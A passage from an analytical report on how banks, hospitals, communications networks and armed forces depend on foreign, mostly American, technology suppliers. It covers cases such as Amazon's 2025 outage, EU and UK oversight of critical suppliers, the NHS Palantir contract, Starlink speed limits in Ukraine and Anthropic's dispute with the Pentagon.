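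An example with invented numbers shows how the damage depends on which models are cut off and for how long. An insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day and can handle all of them with the newest model, or 900 with the previous one. After 18 days without the newest model, it is 1,800 claims behind, which is less than two days' work. If it lost every American model and could process only 200 claims a day by hand, it would be 14,400 behind after 18 days and 144,000 behind after six months. But the office would look for a replacement. If after two months it had an open-weight model running and could handle 700 claims a day, its backlog at six months would be 84,000, still severe but growing by 300 claims a day instead of 800.

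Multiplying the damage from June 2026 to estimate the effect of a longer cut-off could give a figure that is too low or too high. It could be too low because stocks, savings and patience run out, and too high because customers have time to replace what they lost and a reason to spend money on doing so. In June, most customers expected the models to return and waited.

The ban is even weaker evidence about political pressure. Washington demanded nothing from foreign governments, so none had to decide whether to give in. Macron's appeal for access suggests that allies would bargain, but 18 days without one company's newest models gave them little reason to make a serious concession. In the earlier cases, Nayara and the court did not yield. Nayara sued, and the court kept its warrant in force.

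## Dependence in banking and health care

How much leverage a supplier's government could gain over banks and hospitals depends on how well they can function without the supplier's technology. A bank that keeps everything on one cloud provider's machines would lose access to its customers' balances within minutes if the provider stopped serving it. A hospital that lost its foreign scan-reading software would still have radiologists to read the scans. There is good evidence on what happens when a service fails by accident or through crime. But governments have seldom cut off a bank's or a hospital's technology on purpose, so most claims about the effects of deliberate cutoffs in these sectors are inferences from accidents.

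### Cloud hosting of bank systems

A bank's most important software is its ledger, which records what every account holds. Many older banks keep the ledger on their own machines and rent cloud services for their apps, websites and data analysis. If the cloud provider withdrew, these banks would lose their apps, but branches and cash machines might keep working. Some newer banks keep the ledger in the cloud too, and without access to it they cannot check whether a customer has enough money for a payment.

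Monzo, a British bank without branches, runs on Amazon's cloud and keeps a small emergency version of its system on Google's. Monzo says the emergency version costs about 1 per cent as much as the main system, because it handles only essentials such as card payments and transfers. This protects the bank against a failure at Amazon, but an order from the US government could bind both companies.

Amazon's outage on 20 October 2025 shows how far a single fault can spread. Two automated programs updated the same internal address list at nearly the same time and left the address of a widely used database blank. The fault was in northern Virginia, but some of Amazon's worldwide functions depend on that site. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. Amazon repaired the address in under three hours but needed nearly 15 hours to restore normal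 service. Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages, received more than 17 million about over 3,500 companies. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

Outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures at EU financial firms, according to the first annual report on such incidents, which Walker (2026) covers in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. The biggest suppliers are not always to blame. A-Team Insight argues that the incidents that most disrupted trading firms before late 2025 came from companies that regulators had not classed as critical.

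An outage is a poor guide to what would happen if a government forbade Amazon to serve a bank. During the October 2025 outage, Amazon's engineers were trying to restore the service, customers' data was safe, and a bank with a second copy of its systems in another Amazon region could often switch to it. Under a government ban, that copy would stop working too.

### What financial regulators can require

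Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let three EU financial regulators name critical technology suppliers and supervise them directly. According to The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025), regulators worry about the effects of an outage at a supplier used by many banks.

To choose the suppliers, the regulators collected the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. They then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, what role it played in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

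ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies:

- the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle
- the data centre companies Equinix and InterXion
- the telecoms companies Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- the IT services companies Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
- SAP, Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk, which sell business software, financial data or banking technology

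At least ten of the 19 belong to American groups, including all four cloud providers.

PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* describes the regulators' powers, which include annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. About 30 supervisors do this work. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or information request can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. But the regulators can only recommend changes to how a supplier runs its services. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities may, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. Such an order would be hard to use against Microsoft because it would cause much of the disruption the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party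 list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

Britain has a shorter list. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Oracle's British subsidiary and regional subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as the first four "critical third parties". The Bank of England's financial policy committee had warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the powers for that oversight in 2023. Since 13 July 2026 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have jointly overseen the four companies.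 They can demand information, assess how well a service would withstand disruption, and make and enforce rules for the suppliers. Their oversight covers only the resilience of services to the financial sector, and FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though both lists could grow. A committee of British MPs recommended earlier in 2026 that the Treasury designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December signalled that DORA could eventually apply to AI companies.

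These rules should make accidents rarer and recovery faster. They offer much less protection against a foreign government. A regulator can make Amazon show that it could survive a flood or a cyberattack, but it cannot release Amazon from an American legal order. The contract registers may be more useful in that case, since the authorities could use them to see which banks were about to lose which services.

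### Fraud detection and credit decisions

Banks use AI to decide, in a fraction of a second, whether a payment looks fraudulent. Much of this software comes from American companies such as FICO, Visa and Mastercard. Visa bought one of the main British suppliers, Featurespace, in 2024. A bank that lost its fraud model could keep processing payments by using simple rules, such as blocking unusually large transfers to new recipients, but it would make more mistakes.

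In an example with invented numbers, a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model blocks 2,000 payments, 800 of them fraudulent. If the bank lost the model and had to use simple rules, it would block 10,000 payments, only 500 of them fraudulent. Fraudulent payments that get through would rise from 200 to 500 a day, and wrongly blocked payments would rise from 1,200 to 9,500. The bank could loosen the rules to block fewer legitimate payments, but then it would miss more fraud.

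Credit decisions are less urgent, since a bank can make a mortgage applicant wait while staff assess the case by hand. Before relying on a replacement model, the bank has to check that it predicts defaults accurately and does not discriminate. Buying from two AI developers may not reduce the bank's dependence, because competing models may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

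### Card networks and the digital euro

When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank asks the customer's bank to approve the payment, and a card network carries the request and the answer. International networks, mainly Visa and Mastercard, handled 61 per cent of card payments in the euro area in 2022, according to the European Central Bank (ECB). Thirteen of the 20 countries then using the euro had no card network of their own. Visa and Mastercard are not on DORA's list of critical suppliers. The law's EU-level oversight therefore does not cover them, because it applies only to suppliers deemed critical, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

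In banking, the best evidence of services being deliberately cut off comes from card payments. In March 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks. Russia responded to this limited cut-off by building a national system to process card payments inside the country. It had eight years to prepare before Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022. Cards issued by Russian banks then stopped working abroad but kept working in Russian shops.

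American sanctions can also affect individuals in allied countries. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, said the measures had cut him off from American card networks even for payments in Europe.

The ECB cites this dependence as a reason to create a digital euro, electronic cash that it would issue and people would hold through their banks. Its chief economist, Philip Lane, argued in March 2025 that reliance on foreign payment companies exposes Europe to economic pressure and coercion. Shops that take digital payments would generally have to accept the digital euro, and its payments would run on European infrastructure. In October 2025 the ECB said it could be ready to issue the currency in 2029 if legislators passed the necessary law during 2026. It estimated that the digital euro would cost about €1.3 billion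 to develop and about €320 million a year to run.

Critics reply that private companies can give Europe the same independence. Fernando Navarrete, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, suggested in October 2025 that the ECB should issue an online digital euro only if no private payment service covered the whole euro area. European banks were already building one, called Wero, which moves money directly between bank accounts. Banks also fear the cost of adapting their systems and the loss of deposits to the central bank, although the ECB plans to limit how many digital euros each person may hold.

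Russia's experience supports the ECB's claim that domestic processing works as a fallback, but does not show that a central bank has to issue a new currency to get it. The ECB's better argument is that compulsory acceptance would bring shops in at once, whereas Wero has to persuade each one to join. Shops have little reason to do so while nearly all their customers carry Visa or Mastercard. Neither option would end dependence on American technology, since most people would pay with a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software.

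### Patient records and diagnostic software

Foreign companies also supply many of the systems that hold patient records. Epic, an American company, sells hospital records software in Britain, Denmark, Finland and Norway. More than half of England's family doctors use software from EMIS, which the American health company UnitedHealth bought in 2023. If a records system stops working, doctors cannot see a patient's allergies, test results or current medicines unless they have a separate copy.

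On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. In England, the EMIS patient records system failed at most family practices, and staff turned to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. Paper worked for a short time because most patients' recent history was still in the system and would soon be available again. Replacing the software would be a much larger task, because hospitals usually take years to choose, install and learn a new records system.

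Diagnostic AI seems easier to do without. Radiologists can read scans without software that marks suspicious areas, although they may work more slowly or miss more. But they may lose practice while using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital would become more dependent on its AI over time even if the contract stayed the same, and if it lost the AI after several years, it would do worse than it did before buying it.

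### The NHS Federated Data Platform

English hospitals keep information about patients, beds and operating theatres in separate systems. The Federated Data Platform connects them, so a manager can see on one screen which patients need surgery and which theatres are free. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes it as a layer above the existing systems that does not copy everything into one central database. In November 2023 NHS England gave the work to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data company that also sells to armed forces. By June 2026 the platform was in use at 139 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services.

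If Palantir withdrew, hospitals would keep their patient records, which are stored in other systems. Staff would go back to searching several programs and filling in spreadsheets, and waiting lists and discharges would probably become harder to manage. NHS England would also need another way to organise the vaccination programmes it runs through the platform, including those for covid, flu and measles.

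The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says the initial commitment is for only three years, until March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. Palantir may process the data only on NHS instructions, and may not sell it or train AI models on it. All data must stay in Britain, and the NHS can take control of the service in an extreme event.

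Formal control has not settled every dispute about access. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), MPs raised reports that Palantir engineers had received broad administrator access to the part of the platform that handles identifiable data before it reaches the national system. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised for an official privacy assessment that had mentioned only NHS staff. She said that engineers need a legitimate purpose, that their access is time-limited, and that NHS England can audit what they do.

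NHS England also says that storing the data in Britain keeps it under British jurisdiction. But the US CLOUD Act may still cover the data, depending on how much control Palantir's American parent company has over its British subsidiary's systems.

The NHS's contract with Palantir has good exit terms on paper. The NHS can export its data at any time, and the contract covers migration to another supplier. The NHS owns the common data model, a set of standard definitions that lets hospitals describe patients, beds and procedures in the same way. Palantir keeps its underlying software, Foundry. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which some of the tools belong to the bank. A customer who moves to another vault can take the contents but not those tools.

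Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, told the committee that moving to another platform takes one to three years. He said "the benefits will stop as we exit", because work on the old platform has to pause while the new one catches up. Hennessy agreed that the hospitals that gain the most from the platform, those with the weakest technology beforehand, are also the most at risk of lock-in.

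Gill told the committee that before the tender, the government had looked for British companies able to do the work and found none. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, thought Britain had the talent to build an equivalent but doubted it could do so as fast as the leading American companies. Greater Manchester's planning body already uses its own system, which also includes family doctors' records. But that system was not built for running hospitals day to day, and Gill said the area's hospitals use the national platform.

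It is also unclear how much the NHS would lose by leaving the platform. Ministers have said it could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time, and Gill said it had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told MPs that nobody yet knows what would have happened without it. Some of the improvement in waiting lists may come from deleting patients who have died or already had treatment, which shortens the list without treating anyone sooner.

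In November 2026 the UK government extended Palantir's NHS contract to 2029, although two parliamentary committees had recommended against an extension. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The health minister James Frith said that the NHS must avoid "over-dependence" and that the tender will focus on open standards. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove, objects that ministers chose to continue the contract when they could have ended it.

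The new timetable leaves little time to change suppliers. A two-year extension runs to March 2029. If the tender starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the winner will have about two months to take over from Palantir. If it starts in October, the contract will end before the tender does. The government may therefore need to use one of the remaining one-year options, or Palantir may win again, which Frith did not rule out.

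This is strong evidence that a public service can be locked in to a platform even when it has good exit terms and the government says it wants more choice. The US government is not publicly known to have asked Britain for anything in return for the platform, so the case is not evidence of American pressure.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It was handling about 15 billion transactions a year when criminals locked its systems on 21 February 2024. They had got in through a remote login that did not require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth disconnected the systems to contain the attack and paid a ransom of $22 million.

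Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not check insurance cover or get paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94 per cent reported financial harm and 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. The association was lobbying for government help at the time, so its members had reason to stress the damage. But UnitedHealth lent health providers about $9 billion to keep them going, which suggests that the damage was severe.

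Rival companies could process claims, yet 67 per cent of the hospitals surveyed said switching was difficult or very difficult. Pharmacy claims were mostly working again after about two weeks and electronic payments after about three. Some services were not restored until November.

Although the supplier was large, wanted to recover, had ample money and faced no legal obstacle, it needed weeks after the attack to restore its main services and about nine months to restore the rest. The attack also showed that a service can be critical even if it plays no direct part in treating patients, because a hospital that is not paid will eventually struggle to buy medicines and pay nurses. Countries where the state funds hospitals directly are less exposed to this kind of failure, as their hospitals do not depend on a claim for each treatment.

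### Accident and deliberate denial

Substitutes that work after an accident often fail against a deliberate cut-off. The table below compares them. Its right-hand column is mostly inference, though Russia provides direct evidence for card payments.

| Service | Fallback after an accident | Fallback if Washington forbade American supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bank systems in the cloud | Another region or another American cloud | The bank's own machines or a non-American cloud, after months or years of work |
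| Fraud and credit models | Simple rules, staff or a rival model | Simple rules and staff, then an open-weight or local model |
| Card payments | The other card network or cash | A domestic network if one exists, bank transfers or cash |
| Patient records | Backup copies and paper | Backup copies and paper, then a new system over several years |
| Diagnostic AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors without AI, then a non-American product |
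| NHS data platform | The hospitals' original systems | The original systems until a new supplier takes over |

Unlike an accident, a cut-off may also come with warning. Sanctions often include a period for winding down business, although the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models came with almost no notice. Banks and hospitals could use a month's notice to copy data, print records and test their emergency systems.

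The US government would probably find it harder to target hospitals than banks. American sanctions law has long made exceptions for medicines and medical devices, and a government that switched off an ally's patient records would face outrage at home and abroad. Financial sanctions are routine, so a threat against a country's banks or card payments is easier to believe than one against its hospitals. Hospitals are more likely to lose a service through a broad order aimed at something else, as British hospitals did when they lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

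## Dependence in communications and defence

In October 2026, Ukrainian military drones began losing their satellite connection whenever they flew faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The satellites belong to SpaceX, an American company, and the US government was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Officials still dispute who gave the order, but the case is close to what the scenario describes, where a state uses a service it controls to change what another state does. However, the lost connections mattered mainly because a Russian army was attacking.

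### Submarine cables and phone software

Submarine cables carry more than 95 per cent of the data that travels between continents. A cable comes ashore at a landing station, where it joins a national network. The government there can order the operator to disconnect the cable or copy its traffic. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, copied traffic from cables that land in Britain. Encryption now hides most of the content, but often not who is communicating with whom.

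Anyone with a ship and an anchor can also cut an undersea cable. In February 2023, two vessels that Taiwan identified as Chinese cut both cables to its Matsu islands within a week. Residents relied on a slow radio link for about 50 days, and Taiwan could not prove that the crews had acted deliberately. Losing two cables would have had little effect on a country with dozens.

American companies account for most international cable capacity, but Washington has less control than that suggests, because the far end of a cable is usually in another government's jurisdiction. No state today owns the network as Britain once owned the telegraph cables. The United States has mostly used its power over landing licences to keep China out. In 2020, Google and Facebook gave up a planned link to Hong Kong after the US Justice Department advised against licensing it.

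Nearly all smartphones run Apple's iOS or Google's Android. The two companies decide which apps their stores offer, send out security updates and relay notifications, so they can withdraw service from individual apps. After the United States imposed full sanctions on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in April 2022, its app disappeared from both stores. Customers who already had the app could keep using it, and others used the bank's website. The companies also hold records of notifications, which can show which apps a person uses and when. In December 2023 the American senator Ron Wyden disclosed that governments had been demanding these records.

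In May 2019 the US government restricted American supplies to the Chinese company Huawei, and Google stopped licensing its apps and store for new Huawei phones. Existing phones kept working. Huawei could still use the core of Android, which is open source, but few customers outside China wanted a phone without Google's store. The company wrote its own operating system and recovered in China, but it never regained its old position abroad. Governments that see open-weight AI models as a fallback could face a similar problem, because a free model may be worth much less without the services around it.

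### Huawei's network equipment

Huawei is also the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment, with about 30 per cent of sales. A phone company that builds its network from Huawei's radio masts and switches needs Huawei's software updates, spare parts and often its engineers for years. If Beijing ordered Huawei to stop supporting a country, calls would still go through at first, but faults and security holes would accumulate.

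The usual fear is spying. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and someone who maintains a network may be able to see who calls whom or intercept unencrypted messages. American officials said in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the connections that phone companies build for the police. They published no proof, and Huawei denied it. A centre in Britain had examined the company's code since 2010. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious flaws but said British security experts did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The evidence for a Chinese back door is therefore weak, although spies can also get in through flaws in the code.

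Britain nevertheless ordered its phone companies in July 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. It acted because new American export controls had cut Huawei off from the chips it normally used, and British officials said they could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. Washington thus forced a change in British networks by controlling a component that the Chinese equipment in them relied on.

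There is no public record of China shutting down a customer's phone network to extract a concession. But many countries in Africa and Asia buy Huawei's equipment because it is good and cheap, so if the United States were the only AI superpower, it would have to work through networks that a Chinese company maintains, or pay to replace them.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, reaches places that cables do not, including trenches and moving vehicles. Its roughly 10,000 satellites fly low enough to carry live video without much delay. A user's terminal, a flat antenna, connects to whichever satellite is overhead, and the network must track the terminal's location to pass the connection from one satellite to the next. SpaceX can therefore refuse service based on the account, the terminal's location or how fast it is moving. It can also see where an army's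 terminals are, even if the army encrypts its messages. Anthropic had far less precise control when it had to carry out the June 2026 ban.

Ukraine's forces have tens of thousands of Starlink terminals. They use them to coordinate ground troops, move supplies and guide the drones that shoot down incoming Russian drones, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026). For attacks they use Starshield, a military version that runs over the same satellites and that the US government controls. Ukraine also depends on foreign companies for data storage. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe how it changed its rules after the 2022 invasion so that government databases could move to clouds abroad. This dependence made the state safer, because a server in Kyiv was within range of Russian missiles.

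The first serious interruption came in autumn 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region. Elon Musk, the company's owner, ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Beryslav, according to three people cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. At least a hundred terminals stopped working. Liza Brovko, who summarised the Reuters report for the Ukrainian news site Babel, writes that drones and artillery lost their connections and a plan to surround Russian troops went wrong. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

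Many accounts confuse this with a different story about Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had turned off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian naval attack. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction.

In early 2026, SpaceX imposed speed limits on Starlink terminals to help Ukraine, because Russian units were using Starlink to steer attack drones. One unit had used such drones to hit vehicles on the main supply road into western Donbas. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says Ukrainian terminals were exempt because they had access to Starshield. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that this exemption failed without warning on the night of 13 October, forcing troops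 to cancel combat missions. According to Meduza, terminals at one point lost their connection at only 60 to 80 kilometres an hour. Even the milder limit of 160 was a serious problem, because the Shahed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities fly at about 180, too fast for an interceptor held below 160 to catch from behind.

Accounts conflict over who ordered limits on Ukraine's access to SpaceX's satellite network. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites two American officials and a Western one who said the order came from inside the White House. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request, and Musk said that limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president. People familiar with the matter blamed Musk himself in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite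 network, sources say*. President Trump said that neither he nor Musk was responsible. His vice president hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence denied any part in it (ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026)). Musk later acknowledged that SpaceX had slowed the service over drone strikes. He said Ukraine had broken the civilian network's terms by using it for attacks, which Ukrainian officials dispute in Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

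So somebody imposed the limits deliberately, but it is unclear whether a government used a company or the company acted alone. The timing makes government involvement more likely, because American envoys had told Ukrainian officials on 9 October that Washington was frustrated by the refinery attacks. President Volodymyr Zelensky took the limits as retaliation for Ukraine's refusal to stop the attacks.

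Starlink returned to full speed on 24 October, and Ukraine announced no concession. On the same day, its General Staff reported hitting a chemical plant and an electronics plant inside Russia. Neither was a refinery, so Ukraine may have quietly held back from striking refineries, but it had not given up long-range strikes. By the bargaining rule that applies to cloud services, Ukraine should have given in quickly, because it would need years to replace Starlink. But meeting the demand would have weakened Ukraine against an enemy trying to conquer it. Politicians from both American parties were also attacking the restrictions, so Zelensky had reason to expect that the restrictions would not last.

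Zoria (2026) reported in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that a speed cap of 161 kilometres an hour returned on 12 November. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, Myronyshena (2026) cited two Ukrainian military sources who said that by late November the cap applied only over those territories. Ukraine was losing many of its medium-range strike drones there and cancelling some missions. If the sources are right, the supplier can now hamper Ukraine's attacks while leaving most of its other communications alone. Such a limit is easier to maintain than a complete cut-off because it causes less outrage.

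Ukraine has no quick replacement. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, describes the main projects:

| Network | Who is behind it | State of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | Eutelsat, a Franco-British operator | Over 600 satellites in orbit, but the terminals are heavy and cost up to $10,000 |
| IRIS² | European Union | First launches in 2029 at the earliest |
| OBRIA | Ukraine's HIMERA and Denmark's GomSpace | One test satellite in orbit |
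| ICEYE and Nokia | Two Finnish companies, with Ukraine's defence ministry | First satellites in 2028 |

Canada has also put CA$2.3 billion into secure satellite communications from Telesat, whose planned Lightspeed network might serve as Ukraine's backup for Starlink, according to *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). Other armed forces are looking for alternatives to Starlink too, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026).

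OBRIA's test satellite went up on a SpaceX rocket, and so will the next 32 OneWeb satellites. Relying on SpaceX for launches is a much weaker form of dependence than renting the service, because SpaceX could refuse the next launch but cannot switch off another company's satellite once it is in orbit.

### Imported weapons and the F-35 "kill switch"

An army can keep firing an imported howitzer after the government that sold it withdraws support, until it needs shells or a new barrel, but a modern combat aircraft also needs a steady supply of software, data and parts. Farrell and Newman list F-35 maintenance and Starlink, along with dollar clearing, as systems that the US government could use against its allies, according to the Longreads summary of their *Wired* article.

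The F-35 is an American fighter that about twenty countries have bought or ordered. In early 2025, as Washington quarrelled with its allies, a rumour spread that the Pentagon could disable foreign F-35s remotely. No code that does this, credible insider or incident in which jets suddenly failed has come to light, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, and an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI agrees that there is "no explicit kill switch". The F-35 programme office and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, also deny that there is one, though they would do so even if it existed. Most buyers cannot inspect all of the software, so they cannot rule out a kill switch.

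There is much better evidence that the jets would lose their value if American support stopped. The best example is the mission data file, a library that the aircraft loads before a flight. When the jet's sensors pick up a radar signal, its computer checks the library to identify the radar and works out a route on which that radar is least likely to detect the aircraft. If an enemy introduces a new radar or changes an old one, a jet with an outdated file may take a dangerous route. The American military and Lockheed Martin oversee the reprogramming in the United States, as TWZ's *F-35 software could be jailbreaked like an iPhone* points out. That article responds to a Dutch defence minister's suggestion that users could break into the software if they had to. Breaking in would give them control of the computer, but not engine parts or new data on Russian radars.

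An air force that lost American support could still fly its F-35s the next morning. According to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025), however, its ability to fight and get past advanced air defences would be severely compromised over time. How long that would take depends on its stock of parts and how fast the enemy adapts. The loss might hardly matter in a short war, but it would probably ground much of the fleet over several years.

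In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended arms deliveries, and the American satellite company Maxar blocked Ukrainian users from a US government image service. About a week later Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored intelligence sharing and arms deliveries the same day. This is better evidence of successful pressure than the Starlink limits, though the effect of withholding data is hard to separate from that of withholding arms. The concession also required fairly little of Ukraine, because the ceasefire would take effect only if Russia accepted it, and Russia did not. In October 2026 Washington wanted Ukraine to give up something it valued much more.

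### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Armed forces also rent ordinary cloud services, and the provider may object to how they use them. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

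Microsoft decided this on its own authority, after months of protests by employees and outside campaigners. No government is publicly known to have asked for it. The effect was small. Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings out soon after the first articles appeared, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A company acting alone can make a foreign army change supplier, but it can rarely stop the army from doing something while a competitor is willing to help. The American government could close off Amazon and Google as well.

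### Maven and the dispute over Claude

At the start of 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI. Within a year all four had reversed that position, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*. Commercial AI helped choose targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. Google worked on it until its employees protested, and Palantir later built a much larger system under the same name. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, suggests targets and helps officers match them to weapons. In Iran it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Many officers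 work at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the list beforehand, so this rate does not show how long each decision took. Still, few armies could process targets that quickly without such software.

One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If that is right, a developer can be unable to see how an army uses its model, which limits what a supplier could learn about its military customers.

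Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon by then. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which is meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two to one. According to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

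The government's argument resembles the one that Western officials make about Huawei. A developer trains a model to refuse some requests and may change its behaviour with each new version, and the customer cannot tell what has changed by reading the weights. An army could keep an old version on its own servers, but it would then fall behind, like an air force with old mission data. The California ruling casts doubt on the Pentagon's motives, so the designation may reflect anger more than fear. The concern is still reasonable, and it applies more strongly to other countries. Washington can sue, regulate or stop paying an American company that displeases it. A Polish or Japanese defence ministry that relies on Claude has much less influence over Anthropic, and none over US export controls.

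### Whether platforms can replace armies

A state may be able to use cloud services and payment systems as leverage in disputes over taxes or regulation without involving its armed forces. In defence, such leverage is largely tied to military force. The limits on Starlink put pressure on Ukraine because Russian forces were attacking it. In peacetime, a speed limit on drones over four provinces would have mattered little. Allies accept dependence on the F-35 partly because American forces help to protect them. If they doubt that protection, they have less reason to accept the dependence, and several have begun to look for alternatives.

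Control of the data and software an ally relies on may still let a state restrain that ally in ways that once required soldiers. An empire that wanted to restrain a client's army often had to station officers in the army's headquarters. The US government can now restrain Ukrainian drones over a particular region from an office in America, and can reverse that decision within hours.

Against an enemy, the same platforms mostly make an army more effective. Decades of sanctions had kept Iran off American clouds and out of American banking, so in 2026 the United States had little left to switch off. It used Maven to choose targets faster, but aircraft and missiles still had to hit them. Iran replied by attacking energy facilities and largely closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Experts cited in the Straits Times report on the Starshield order said this was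 the main cause of the high fuel prices that Trump blamed on Ukraine's refinery strikes. The United States, which had the most advanced AI and could slow an ally's drones within hours, could not keep the strait open against a much poorer enemy with missiles.

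## Whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

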